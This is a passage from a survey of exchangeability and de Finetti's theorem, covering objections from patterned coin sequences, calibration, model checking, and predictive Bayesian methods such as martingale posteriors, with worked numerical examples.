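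In the 2025 blog post *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a coin whose first twenty tosses land HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT. He thinks the next toss is more likely to be heads than tails, because he takes seriously the hypothesis that the coin will keep alternating. The series THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT also has ten heads and ten tails, but he thinks it could just as well continue either way. Someone with exchangeable beliefs must give both series the same probability and make the same forecast after each. If their Q is uniform, the forecast is (10 + 1)/(20 + 2), or one half.

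A different Q might change the forecast, but it would change it equally for both series. To treat them differently, a person needs beliefs that are not exchangeable. Suppose they give probability 1/1000 to the hypothesis that the coin strictly alternates, starting with heads, and 999/1000 to exchangeable beliefs with a uniform Q. The alternating series is certain under the first hypothesis, and under the second it has probability

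10! × 10!/21! = 1/3,879,876.

The odds in favour of alternation are therefore 3,879,876/999, or about 3,884 to 1. The next table shows how quickly a small initial weight comes to dominate.

| Tosses so far, all alternating | Probability of the series under the uniform Q | Odds on strict alternation | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 to 1 | 0.5005 |
| 4 | 1/30 | 0.03 to 1 | 0.515 |
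| 10 | 1/2,772 | 2.8 to 1 | 0.868 |
| 14 | 1/51,480 | 52 to 1 | 0.990 |
| 20 | 1/3,879,876 | 3,884 to 1 | 0.9999 |

If the 21st toss lands tails, strict alternation is refuted, and the person returns to the uniform Q and gives heads a probability of 11/23 on the next toss.

The combined belief is not exchangeable, because it gives the alternating series a probability of about 0.001 and the irregular series with the same counts only 0.00000026. But de Finetti's theorem still applies to the part of it that is exchangeable. Schwarz suggests extending the idea to a finite list of patterns, such as HHTHHT repeated. He hesitates to call the remaining belief exchangeable, because it excludes the listed patterns but not their irregular rearrangements. This shouldn't matter, because unless Q gives 0 or 1 a positive probability, each endless pattern already has probability zero under the exchangeable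 part, so excluding it changes no other probability. With countable additivity, the same is true of a countably infinite list.

Longer lists can be powerful. *Multistep Bayesian strategy in coin-tossing games and its application to asset trading* (Takeuchi, Kumon and Takemura, 2008) shows that a gambler who mixes countably many Bayesian betting strategies can profit from arbitrary patterns of departure from independent tosses. Schwarz mentions a more ambitious mixture, the "universal prior" that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which favours series that a short computer program can produce. Under this prior, two series of the same length almost never have the same probability. However, nobody can compute it, and Schwarz suspects that this kind of limit explains why people's beliefs are roughly symmetrical.

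De Finetti could accept all this. If someone would forecast heads after the alternating series, their beliefs about the coin were never exchangeable, so the theorem never applied to them. But hardly anyone would still give heads a probability of one half after a thousand alternating tosses, so hardly anyone has fully exchangeable beliefs even about a coin. For most people, the theorem describes only their beliefs conditional on no pattern governing the results.

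### Certainty of randomness

The philosopher Stephen Spielman had raised a related problem in *Exchangeability and the Certainty of Objective Randomness* (1976). People with infinitely exchangeable beliefs are certain that the proportion of heads settles down to some value. They are also certain that it settles to the same value among the tosses that follow a tail, among the even-numbered tosses, and in any other selection made by a fixed rule using only earlier results, provided the rule selects infinitely many tosses. The mathematician Richard von Mises had used this property to define a random sequence. So a person who judges the tosses exchangeable may be very unsure of the limiting frequency but is certain that the series is random in this sense.

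This opinion has consequences even in a finite series. Someone who judges a thousand tosses exchangeable, and learns only that 500 landed heads, must be about 95% sure that the proportion of heads after a tail is within about 0.06 of the proportion after a head. In an alternating series, the proportion is 1 after a tail and 0 after a head. Judging the tosses exchangeable is therefore incompatible with taking any such pattern seriously, even though it looks like a modest admission that the order carries no information.

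The certainty is still one person's belief about results, and von Mises's definition mentions only frequencies, so a believer in objective chance would go too far in concluding that exchangeability brings objective randomness back under another name. *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle* (2025) develops a view of this kind, in which a statistical constraint replaces the usual law about chances. But Spielman's point creates a difficulty for subjectivists who present exchangeability as a cautious starting point. Anyone who is certain of randomness cannot learn from experience that they were wrong, because Bayes's theorem never raises a probability of zero.

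Philip Dawid found that this difficulty extends beyond exchangeable beliefs. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), he considered a forecaster who gives a probability for each event in turn, such as rain each day. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for other percentages. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must expect to be well calibrated in the long run.

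*One Probability, Two Roles* (Lu, 2026) sets out the mathematics behind results of this kind. Let Xₜ be 1 if the event happens on occasion t and 0 if it doesn't, and let pₜ be the forecast just before. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the error Xₜ − pₜ averages zero given everything known at the time. Errors on different occasions are therefore uncorrelated, and none has a variance above 1/4, so the average of n errors has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), or 0.005 for 10,000 forecasts. The same reasoning applies to any selection of occasions the forecaster could make in advance, such as the days after a dry day, as long as it includes infinitely many occasions.

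The alternating coin shows how such an expectation can fail. After every tail, the person with the uniform Q gives heads a probability of exactly one half, yet the next toss always lands heads. Before the first toss, the person had given probability zero to any lasting discrepancy of this kind. The person still seems well calibrated, because from the tenth toss on all the forecasts round to 0.5 and half the tosses land heads.

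Dawid thought this result damaging to the theory of coherence. Real forecasters are often badly calibrated, and a sensible one would keep that possibility in mind, but a coherent forecaster must rule out being badly calibrated. In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, Dawid says that de Finetti's approach has influenced him enormously, but he takes seriously the criticism that it needs something further to be more than a branch of psychology. Comparing forecasts with frequencies links them to the world, but coherence alone does not determine what the forecaster should do when the two disagree.

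### Gillies and objective independence

The philosopher Donald Gillies (2000), in *The subjective theory*, accepts degrees of belief for matters such as tomorrow's weather or the winner of an election, but thinks other probabilities seem completely objective. The probability that an atom of a particular uranium isotope will disintegrate within a year can be calculated from figures in physics textbooks, and seems to him just as objective as the isotope's mass. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who developed the subjective theory independently of de Finetti, dealt with such cases by allowing two concepts of probability. De Finetti instead tried to explain them through exchangeability.

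Gillies rejects this explanation because he thinks it is reasonable to treat results as exchangeable only if they are objectively independent, so a person must first judge that they are independent. On his view, exchangeability can't replace the notion of objective independence, because using it sensibly depends on that notion. *Gillies’ Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 4* (2014), a blogger's summary, reports his conclusion that there seem to be objective probabilities, and that relative frequencies help people to study them.

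A coin-tossing game illustrates the danger he has in mind. Someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly and, after each toss, writes 1 if heads have come up at least as often as tails so far, and 0 otherwise. An observer who sees only these ones and zeros, and doesn't know the rule, judges them exchangeable with a uniform Q. Suppose the record is 900 ones followed by 99 zeros. The observer's probability that the next entry is a one is 901/1001, or 0.90.

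Someone who knows the rule would say 0.01. The first zero appeared when tails went one ahead, and heads have not caught up since. If tails have been ahead for an odd number m of tosses, the probability that heads draw level on the next toss is 1/(m + 1). If m is even, the probability is zero, because tails are at least two ahead. Although the coin tosses are independent, the entries in the record depend heavily on one another. The observer cannot discover this by applying Bayes's theorem, because the forecasts use only the total numbers of ones and zeros.

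The example supports Gillies's claim that a careless judgement of exchangeability can lead to absurd forecasts, but it doesn't show that the judgement has to rest on objective independence. Draws from the Pólya urn are not objectively independent, yet a person's knowledge of how the urn works should lead them to regard the colours as exchangeable.

Gillies could reply that this person also assumes each ball in the urn has an equal chance of being drawn, and that this chance is an objective probability. A subjectivist would call the assumption another judgement of symmetry, about the balls. This returns to the earlier dispute over whether physical facts can support such a judgement directly, without an intermediate belief about chance. On either view, the observer of the ones and zeros had no good reason to ignore their order.

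### Testing the model

Working statisticians have often been more concerned with whether their models fit than with what chance is. David Freedman helped to prove the error bounds for finite exchangeable sequences, but he was a severe critic of statistical modelling. In *Some Issues in the Foundation of Statistics* (1997), he argues that objectivists and subjectivists share the problem of model validation, which means showing that a model suits the data. Statistical models began with games of chance and have worked well in the physical and life sciences, but he sees basic difficulties in applying them to social phenomena.

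Freedman contrasts regression, a technique for relating one quantity to others, with Hooke's law, which describes how a spring stretches under a load. Anyone who doubts Hooke's law can test it by hanging another weight on the spring. A regression of income on years of schooling needs the further assumption that people with the same recorded characteristics are alike in the ways that matter, and there is usually no comparable test of that assumption. Calling it a judgement of exchangeability makes clear whose opinion it is, but provides no evidence for it. In *Discussion of David Freedman’s “Some Issues in the Foundations of Statistics”*, Berger (1997) agrees that scepticism about models is healthy, but questions whether there is any real alternative to using them.

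One answer is to use models without believing them. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, reject the idea that Bayesian statistics consists of starting with a prior and repeatedly revising it by Bayes's theorem. They think its most successful applications are more like testing a scientific hypothesis. The statistician proposes a model that includes the prior, derives its consequences, compares them with the data and changes the model if they don't fit. Bayes's theorem applies within the model but does not cover this checking and revision. Gelman and Shalizi complain that the traditional view has encouraged researchers to skip the checks, and that some theorists have actively discouraged checking.

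On this account, the prior need not be anyone's opinion. In *Does statistics have an ontology?* (2013), the philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes Gelman and Christian Robert's complaint about critics who suppose that Bayesians believe their assumptions instead of treating them as "counters in a mathematical game". She remarks that this surprises those who thought Bayesians meant it. Gelman gives a practical reason for the attitude in *U-PHIL*. If people could write down a prior that they fully believed, they could just as well look at the data and write down their posterior without calculating it.

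A check on the alternating coin illustrates this and needs no prior. Under any exchangeable beliefs, if ten of twenty tosses landed heads, all 184,756 arrangements are equally probable. Only two of them alternate throughout, so the probability of strict alternation is about one in 92,000. A statistician who follows Gelman and Shalizi would conclude that the model is wrong and look for a better one. Someone certain of exchangeability would call the result an extraordinary coincidence and keep forecasting one half.

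The check does involve a choice of what to count. The irregular series is also just one of 184,756 arrangements, and nobody would reject exchangeability because of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) makes the same point about a test in which a student guesses whether milk or tea went into a cup first. Every sequence of right and wrong guesses has the same probability if the student is only guessing, so the result of the test depends on how the statistician groups the sequences. A statistician who counts the switches between heads and tails already thinks alternation is worth looking for, and a traditional Bayesian will say that this thought belongs in the prior.

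Such checks test the frequentist's assumption as much as the subjectivist's. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (2025) shows that, for infinite sequences, a procedure that rejects exchangeability also rejects the assumption that the observations are i.i.d., and vice versa. This is because exchangeable probabilities are averages of i.i.d. ones, so a result that is very improbable under every i.i.d. model is also very improbable under every average of them. For instance, the twenty alternating tosses have a probability of at most 1/2²⁰, about one in a million, whatever θ is, and therefore whatever Q is.

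For finite sequences, exchangeability does not imply that the observations are i.i.d. given a parameter. If someone shuffles ten red and ten black cards and turns them over one by one, a strictly alternating series that starts with red has probability 1/184,756, more than five times the highest probability possible under any i.i.d. model.

### Enlarging the model

Bernardo and Smith also expect people to reconsider their models, but within the Bayesian framework. They advise anyone who has settled on a model to ask whether a few observations might be aberrant, whether the scale of measurement is suitable or logarithms would be better, whether any relevant factors have been left out, and whether neighbouring results could be correlated if the observations were made one after another.

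Each question leads to a larger model with an extra parameter γ (gamma), and setting γ to zero gives back the original. For correlation over time, observations h steps apart have correlation γ^h. A prior over γ expresses how plausible the person finds various departures from the original model, and the person then updates it on the data. Bernardo and Smith think this is often a natural way to check a model, and it also indicates the direction in which the model needs to change.

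Their example concerns measurements, but the method also works for coins. Suppose a coin lands heads half the time overall, and each toss differs from the last with probability (1 − γ)/2. If γ is 0, the tosses are independent, and if γ is −1, they alternate. A person gives probability 0.9 to γ = 0 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the values from −1 to 1. The twenty alternating tosses have probability 1/2²⁰ if γ = 0 and 1/40 when averaged over the spread of values, so the odds on some correlation rise from 1:9 to about 2,900:1. Even someone who initially gave correlation a probability of 0.001 would end with odds of 26:1 on it.

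When the pattern is less obvious, the starting weights can determine the conclusion. If the twenty tosses contain thirteen switches instead of nineteen, the probabilities in the two cases are almost equal, at 1/1,048,576 and 1/1,085,280, so the person's opinion about correlation hardly changes. Thirteen is well above the nine or ten switches that independent tosses typically produce, and a statistician who noticed this might add γ to the model only after seeing the data. The weight on γ would then no longer be a prior, and the person would have to guess what they would have thought beforehand.

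Adding γ also covers only the departures it describes, and so does retreating to one of the forms of partial exchangeability. Suppose a person's beliefs are a mixture of Markov chains, with independent uniform priors for the probability of heads after a head and after a tail. After the twenty alternating tosses, this person's probability of heads next is 10/11, which is much better than one half. But if the series is HHT repeated seven times and then another H, seven of the earlier heads were followed by a head and seven by a tail. The person's probability of heads next is then one half, although the next toss in the pattern is clearly a head. Markov chains with longer memories would capture HHT but still miss more complicated patterns. Schwarz therefore doubts that a rational person's beliefs would have any of these symmetries.

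Bernardo and Smith's method keeps the whole analysis coherent, provided that people think of the possible departures in advance. Gelman and Shalizi's approach can reveal departures that nobody had thought of, but it gives up the claim that the prior and the likelihood express someone's settled beliefs. In practice, a person can combine the two by including the departures they think plausible, looking for others afterwards, and admitting that their first model only approximated what they believed.

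### When the results respond to the forecasts

The patterns in the examples so far do not depend on the forecasts, but forecasts can also influence results. For example, a goalkeeper might use Laplace's rule to forecast whether a striker will shoot left. A striker who knows this can shoot right whenever the goalkeeper's probability of a left shot is at least one half, and left otherwise.

| Penalty | Goalkeeper's probability of left | Shot |
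|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Right |
| 2 | 1/3 | Left |
| 3 | 1/2 | Right |
| 4 | 2/5 | Left |
| 5 | 1/2 | Right |
| 6 | 3/7 | Left |

The striker's shots alternate between left and right forever. Half of them go left, and the goalkeeper's forecasts approach one half, so they match the long-run frequency. But the striker never shoots to the side the goalkeeper thinks more likely, even though the goalkeeper's beliefs are coherent and exchangeable throughout.

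Lu distinguishes the probabilities that a forecaster uses from those that govern the results. Coherence concerns only the forecaster's, so a coherent forecaster's beliefs can differ from the observed frequencies. If the results are exchangeable under the governing probabilities, and the forecaster uses those same probabilities, the forecasts and the observed proportion are certain to approach the same limit. Lu regards this as a special case that is typically absent in what the paper calls adaptive regimes, where forecasts and actions affect later results. For example, an online platform recommends the items it forecasts its users will click on, and the recommendations gradually change what the users like.

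Lu also proves that forecasts can be correct at every step even if the frequency never settles. This can happen even without feedback. Suppose a machine tosses coins in blocks that double in length, and the chance of heads alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 from block to block. A forecaster who knows the schedule gives the right probability every time, and the average error approaches zero. But the proportion of heads keeps swinging between about 0.4 and 0.6, so there is no limiting frequency for a parameter to represent.

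Lu concludes that anyone who makes a claim about long-run frequencies should specify what they assume will stay fixed if the process is repeated. This applies to clinical trials that assign treatments based on earlier results, and to AI systems. Lu suggests that a mismatch between the two sets of probabilities may help explain some of the confident but unsupported statements that AI systems produce, though Lu does not claim that it is the general cause.

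A strict follower of de Finetti would object to the governing probabilities because they look like objective chances, but could treat these probabilities as the beliefs of a better-informed person, such as someone who has watched the striker study the goalkeeper. The practical advice would stay the same. The goalkeeper's prior was a belief about the long-run proportion of shots to the left, and that belief turned out not to help in stopping them.

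### Hume's problem

All these doubts bear on whether anything can justify inferences from past experience to the future. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that nothing can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses in the philosophy of statistics. One is to look for a foundation for statistical methods, and the other is to reinterpret their results so that the problem no longer arises.

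Exchangeability already includes the expectation that future tosses will be like past ones, so de Finetti's theorem does not answer Hume's question of why anyone should expect this. The theorem does imply that nearly everyone with infinitely exchangeable beliefs must learn from past results, and Zabell had good reason to admire de Finetti's forecasting rule. De Castro and Al-Najjar (2009), in *A Subjective Foundation of Objective Probability*, describe exchangeability as a way to formalise the intuitive idea of similarity and its role in guiding decisions.

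Experience cannot supply the missing justification without a similar assumption. Suppose someone has tossed a hundred pins many times each, and the order of the results was irrelevant for every pin. By Laplace's rule, the probability that order will be irrelevant for the next pin is 101/102. But this calculation treats the pins as exchangeable, so it needs the same kind of judgement about pins instead of tosses.

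Replacing exchangeability with a mixture of patterns does not avoid the problem either. For any definite forecasting method, there is a logically possible series in which the less expected result happens every time. A coherent forecaster gives the first n results of such a series a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ, but the series could still occur, so no prior can guarantee successful forecasts.

The theorem therefore moves Hume's problem into the judgement of symmetry. It fits the second response better than the first, since it reinterprets a statistical conclusion as a consequence of the data and the person's prior beliefs. Moving the problem is still useful. "The future will resemble the past" is too vague to apply to the alternating coin, because both "half the tosses land heads" and "heads always follows tails" describe its past. A person who judges the tosses exchangeable has chosen to rely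 on the first regularity and ignore the second, and other people can examine and dispute that choice.

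## Bayesian inference that starts from predictions, 2000 to 2026

People can directly state which past regularities they choose to rely on by giving a forecasting rule, which assigns probabilities to the next observation after any series of results. Since 2000, several statisticians have started Bayesian inference from such rules. The usual analysis goes from a prior and a likelihood to a posterior, and then to a forecast. In the predictive approach, the statistician chooses the forecasts, and the prior and posterior follow from them if they exist.

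### Which rules have a prior behind them

Multiplying successive forecasts gives the probability of any finite sequence of observations. By a theorem of Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea, almost any forecasting rule determines exactly one joint distribution for the infinite sequence. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues see this predictive approach as in line with de Finetti, Dubins and Savage. Fortini (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Predictive Bayes*, lists flexibility, interpretability and simple computation among the approach's practical advantages.

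Since almost any rule is coherent, the statistician needs a way to tell which ones are exchangeable. Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini (2000), in *Exchangeability, Predictive Distributions and Parametric Models*, gave a test that covers much more general observations than de Finetti's 1952 test for tosses. A rule is exchangeable exactly when it meets two conditions after every possible past:

- the forecast does not depend on the order of the past observations;
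- the next two observations can trade places, so that a result in A followed by one in B is as probable as a result in B followed by one in A.

The second condition allows any two neighbouring results to be swapped, and the first ensures that the swap does not change any later forecast. Repeated swaps of neighbours can produce any order, so the two conditions together are enough for exchangeability.

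A rule can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose someone gives a drawing pin a probability of 0.6 of landing point up (recorded as 1) when there have been more ones than zeros, 0.4 when there have been more zeros, and 0.5 when the counts are equal. These forecasts don't depend on the order of past results. But if the first result is 1, the probability that the next two are 1, 0 is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while the probability that they are 0, 1 is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The rule is therefore not exchangeable, and no prior over θ produces these forecasts.

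Some simple judgements lead to rules that pass. The weaker postulate that Johnson adopted in place of his combination postulate makes the probability of each kind of outcome depend only on how often that kind has occurred and on the total number of observations. Zabell completed Johnson's argument that, with three or more kinds, exchangeable forecasts of this sort must have the form

(α_j + n_j) / (α + n),

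provided that every sequence has positive probability and the observations are not independent. Here n_j is the count for kind j, the α_j are positive constants, and α is their sum. The prior is then a Dirichlet distribution. Fortini and Petrone extend the result to measurements. If the probability that the next measurement falls in any given range depends only on how many earlier ones fell in it, the prior must be Ferguson's Dirichlet process. They consider the postulate reasonable only for categories. A person forecasting whether someone weighs between 69 and 70 kilograms should take some notice of an earlier weight of 70.1.

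Parameters can emerge in the same way. If forecasts depend on the data only through a summary, such as the average, and change continuously with it, then the model is parametric. Its parameter is the limit of the summary as observations accumulate.

### The martingale posterior

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, turned this approach into a general method of inference. They argue that people are uncertain about a quantity because they have not seen all the observations. Anyone who had the complete data could simply calculate the proportion, average or median they wanted. The method fills in the missing observations by simulation:

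1. Use the forecasting rule to find the probabilities for the next observation.
2. Draw an observation at random with those probabilities.
3. Add it to the data and update the forecast.
4. Repeat until the series is very long, and record the value of the quantity of interest.
5. Return to the original data and repeat the whole procedure many times.

Fong and colleagues call this predictive resampling, and they call the distribution of the recorded values the martingale posterior.

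Suppose a pin has landed point up in two of three tosses, and the forecaster follows the (k + 1)/(n + 2) rule. The forecast for the fourth toss is 3/5, so a computer draws a one, meaning point up, with that probability. If it draws a one, the next forecast is 4/6, and if it draws a zero, the next forecast is 3/6. The computer continues for thousands of simulated tosses. The forecasts may settle near 0.7 in one run and near 0.4 in another, because the early draws affect all later forecasts.

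The distribution of these results can be found exactly. Multiplying the forecasts and counting the possible orders gives the probability of j ones in m simulated tosses:

12(j + 1)(j + 2)(m − j + 1) / [(m + 1)(m + 2)(m + 3)(m + 4)].

When m is large and j/m is close to θ, this is approximately 12θ²(1 − θ)/m. The long-run proportions therefore have density 12θ²(1 − θ), the same posterior that Bayes's theorem gave this forecaster earlier. This is the Beta(3, 2) distribution, which has mean 3/5. The forecaster did not write down a prior, but the rule implies a uniform one.

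In practice, a computer can simulate only a finite number of tosses. Over ten tosses, including the original three, the proportion of ones has a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.183. Over a thousand, the mean is 0.600 and the standard deviation is 0.200, almost the same as in the limit. If the series will only ever have ten tosses, as with a batch of known size, the ten-toss figures are exact.

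The agreement with Bayes's theorem is an instance of a result that the American mathematician Joseph Doob published in 1949. By a Bayesian's own probabilities, the posterior mean converges to θ as the data grow. Drawing θ from the posterior therefore gives the same distribution as drawing the missing observations and calculating the limit of the posterior mean. Fong and colleagues illustrated this with ten measurements from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a standard normal prior for its mean, which gave a posterior mean of 1.84. In each run they added 1,000 simulated measurements to the data, and the resulting means followed the usual posterior very closely.

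Doob's argument relies on a property called a martingale, which means that the average of the next forecast, weighted by the present probabilities, equals the present forecast. After two ones in three tosses,

3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5.

Simulated tosses carry no information about the pin, so they should not raise or lower the forecast on average. This property also guarantees that the forecasts in each run converge with probability one.

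Fortini and Petrone show that the size of the updates can replace the simulation when there is plenty of data. They multiply the change in forecast at each step m by m, square the result, and average over the n steps. Under certain conditions, this average divided by n is approximately the posterior variance. For Laplace's rule with 60 ones in 100 tosses, the method gives a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with an exact value of 0.048. Their extreme case is a forecaster who never updates, so the forecasts converge immediately but the forecaster learns nothing.

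The simplest rule for general data is that the next observation will repeat one of the n past ones, each with probability 1/n. Predictive resampling with this rule is the Bayesian bootstrap, which the statistician Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. It keeps the observed data and adds simulated future observations, updating the probabilities after each one. For two ones and a zero, it gives the proportion of ones a Beta(2, 1) distribution, with mean 2/3. Bradley Efron's earlier bootstrap also starts from the observed data, but it repeatedly draws a new data set of size n without updating the probabilities, to show how much an estimate would vary if the experiment were repeated.

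### Exchangeable only in the limit

Prediction rules for continuous measurements are hard to make flexible, quick to compute and exchangeable all at once. Many statisticians therefore replace exchangeability with a weaker condition, which Olav Kallenberg studied in 1988 and Patrizia Berti, Luca Pratelli and Pietro Rigo named in 2004. Observations are conditionally identically distributed, or c.i.d., if at every step the forecast based on past observations is the same for the next observation as for any later one. This is equivalent to the martingale property for the whole forecast distribution.

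All exchangeable beliefs are c.i.d., and c.i.d. beliefs keep some of the most useful features of exchangeability. With probability one, the forecasts and the observed frequencies converge to the same limit. Future observations also become exchangeable in the limit, meaning that the joint distribution of any fixed number of them approaches an exchangeable one. But c.i.d. beliefs need not be stationary, so the joint probabilities for a stretch of observations can depend on where it starts. A c.i.d. series that is also stationary is exchangeable.

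Fong and colleagues use this freedom to estimate smooth curves. Each new observation adds a small bump to the forecast curve near its own value and shrinks the rest of the curve. They shape the bump so that the martingale property holds. The simulated runs are independent, so many can run at once, and the method avoids Markov chain Monte Carlo, the slower simulation technique that most Bayesian software uses. A weight of 1/(i + 1) on the bump for observation i worked well for estimating the curve but produced too little uncertainty in resampling, so Fong and colleagues multiplied it by 2 − 1/i. Although the choice of weight doesn't look like a prior, it strongly affects the results and acts partly as one.

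Fortini and Petrone apply the idea to algorithms that people already use. In online gradient descent, a computer learns to sort items into two types by adjusting coefficients slightly after each item, in the direction that would have reduced its error. If the current coefficients are used to forecast the next item, the coefficients form a martingale and converge to a random limit. The past adjustments then give an approximate posterior for that limit, which adds a measure of uncertainty to a method that originally provided only an estimate.

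Work of this kind is now common. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026) extends each data set to ten times its original size. *Martingale Posterior Cox Processes* (2026) applies the approach to events whose rate varies. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) weakens the c.i.d. condition further.

Without exchangeability, the order of the results can affect the forecast. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5 and, after each toss, moves a fifth of the way towards the latest result. After 1, 0 the forecast is 0.48, and after 0, 1 it is 0.52. The rule defines a joint distribution under which the tosses are c.i.d., so it doesn't expose the forecaster to a Dutch book. But two people who follow it and see the same results in different orders will make different forecasts. Fong and colleagues accept that their approach gives up the usual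 coherence of belief updating along with exchangeability.

A forecaster who uses this rule must also be certain that the pin will eventually land the same way every time. The martingale property means that the forecasts must converge. Each toss moves the forecast a fifth of the way towards 0 or 1, so the movements can shrink to zero only if the forecast itself approaches 0 or 1 and the results eventually all agree. Laplace's rule avoids this because the nth result moves the forecast only 1/(n + 2) of the way, so its steps shrink as the results accumulate.

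### What the mean leaves open

Two papers from 2026 examine how much these methods specify. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, point out that the martingale condition fixes only the mean of the limit, θ. For exchangeable tosses, the mean is enough to forecast one toss but not two. The probability that the next two tosses are both 1 is the average of θ², which equals the square of the mean plus the variance. With a mean of 0.6, this probability can be anything from 0.36 to 0.6.

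| Distribution of the limit | Next toss is a one | Next two are ones | Next five are ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Beta(3, 2) | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Weight 0.6 on 1 and 0.4 on 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The difference can matter in practice. Polson and Zantedeschi consider four components, each with a 10% probability of failure. If the failure rate is known to be 0.1, all four fail with probability 0.0001. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, that probability is more than six times as high. They prove that an analysis determines the probabilities of runs of every length if and only if it determines the whole distribution of the limit.

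They acknowledge that this criticism applies to the bare condition and not to rules that specify every forecast. The (k + 1)/(n + 2) rule gives two more ones a probability of 3/5 × 4/6 = 0.4 without any mention of a distribution for θ. In general, the probability of two more ones is 0.6 times the person's forecast after seeing the first, so it depends on how strongly they would react to it. A c.i.d. rule could even lower the forecast to 0.5 after a one and raise it to 0.75 after a zero. The average forecast is still 0.6, but the probability of two more ones is only 0.30, which is impossible for exchangeable tosses. Statisticians who choose a forecast therefore also have to choose how it will change.

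### Two misunderstandings

Dreassi, Leisen and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped to develop the c.i.d. approach, wrote *Some Cautionary Tales About Bayesian Predictive Inference*. They do not reject the approach, but they think its users often make two mistakes.

A forecasting rule can express a person's own probabilities for the data or estimate an unknown distribution that the person thinks produced the data, and it is a mistake to confuse the two. After k ones in n tosses, the rule behind the Bayesian bootstrap gives the next toss a probability k/n of being a one. This is a sensible estimate of an unknown proportion. But someone who uses k/n as their own forecast from the second toss on must be certain that all the tosses will land the same way, and so gives two ones and a zero a probability of zero.

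Dreassi and colleagues find it unclear which reading predictive resampling requires. Fong and colleagues use the rule only for observations that come after the data, and under the rule those observations are exchangeable. The Beta(2, 1) distribution is then a coherent opinion about future tosses. However, the only prior that leads to it by Bayes's theorem is proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)], which has infinite total weight, so nobody could have reached this opinion by updating a proper prior on those three tosses.

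The same confusion affects talk of "the prior induced by" a rule. Dreassi and colleagues say that this phrase makes sense only if the rule gives the person's own probabilities and they are fully or partially exchangeable. A rule's forecasts can ignore the order of past data without the probabilities being exchangeable, as in the case of the rule that follows the majority.

After n different measurements, a rule by the statistician Bruce Hill gives the next one a probability of 1/(n + 1) of falling into each of the n + 1 gaps between them, counting the two open ends. If ties are impossible, exchangeability alone implies these probabilities before anyone sees the values. Hill proved that no exchangeable beliefs can keep them once the values are known, for every n. In *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about conformal prediction, which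 uses ranks to produce prediction ranges with a guaranteed rate of success. Their proof assumes countable additivity, which de Finetti did not require. Dropping this assumption allows such beliefs, but Datta and colleagues show that anyone who holds them is then open to a sure loss from an infinite collection of bets.

The other mistake is to expect too much of exchangeability in the limit, since two rules can make almost identical forecasts and still imply very different priors on θ. After k heads in n tosses, the forecasts k/n and (k + 1)/(n + 2) grow closer as n increases. Used from the start, however, k/n implies that all the tosses will land the same way, while (k + 1)/(n + 2) implies a uniform prior on θ from 0 to 1.

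Even a complete posterior for the limit also doesn't determine short-run forecasts unless the tosses are exchangeable. For the earlier forecaster, who moves a fifth of the way towards each result, the forecast is 0.6 after a single 1 and would be 0.68 after another, so the next two results are both 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.408. This person thinks that the long-run proportion of 1s will be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. If the tosses were exchangeable with that mixing distribution, the next two would both be 1 with probability 0.6.

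Dreassi and colleagues also construct a series that becomes exchangeable in the limit but has no long-run average. Each observation adds fresh noise to a level that drifts more and more slowly. Far along the series, the level hardly changes over any fixed number of observations, so they look like independent measurements around an unknown mean. But the drift never stops, so the covariance falls from almost 1 between observations 1,000 and 1,001 to only 0.1 between observations 1,000 and 100,000. This series is not c.i.d., so it does not undermine martingale posteriors directly. However, Dreassi and colleagues warn that the usual large-sample intervals for a long-run average can fail even for c.i.d. series, so approximations like Fortini and Petrone's need extra conditions on the updates.

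### The parameter as an output

In the pin example, θ appears only at the end, as the value that a simulated proportion approaches. This supports de Finetti's claim that people can obtain the parameter from forecasts of observable results, but they still have to make the choice that a prior expresses. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) calls its method "prior-free" but explains that this means only that nobody specifies an explicit prior for the parameter. After two ones in three tosses, resampling with (k + 50)/(n + 100) gives a narrow distribution centred near 0.505 instead of Beta(3, 2). Choosing between the two rules amounts to choosing between their priors. Fong and colleagues accept that this choice is subjective, but no more so than the choice of a likelihood.

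The order of construction also does not determine whether the pin has an objective chance. The simulated tosses come from the forecaster's probabilities, so their frequencies would converge in the same way even if the real pin were about to bend. Fortini and Petrone interpret the posterior as uncertainty about the common limit of forecasts and frequencies, and they stress that a forecasting rule describes learning, not the physical process behind the data. Fong and colleagues instead assume that the data come from an unknown true distribution and treat the martingale posterior as uncertainty about its properties. The same Beta(3, 2) distribution can describe an opinion about the pin's chance or about the frequency in a long series of tosses.

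## Chance as a projection of belief, 2009 to 2026

A radium-227 atom has an even chance of decaying within about 42 minutes. This sounds like a fact about radium, so anyone who follows de Finetti in denying that objective chances exist has to explain what the statement means and whether it can be true. Some recent writers treat chance as a useful device. Others treat it as a projection, meaning that people describe a feature of their own beliefs as a feature of the world.

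### Probabilities as instruments

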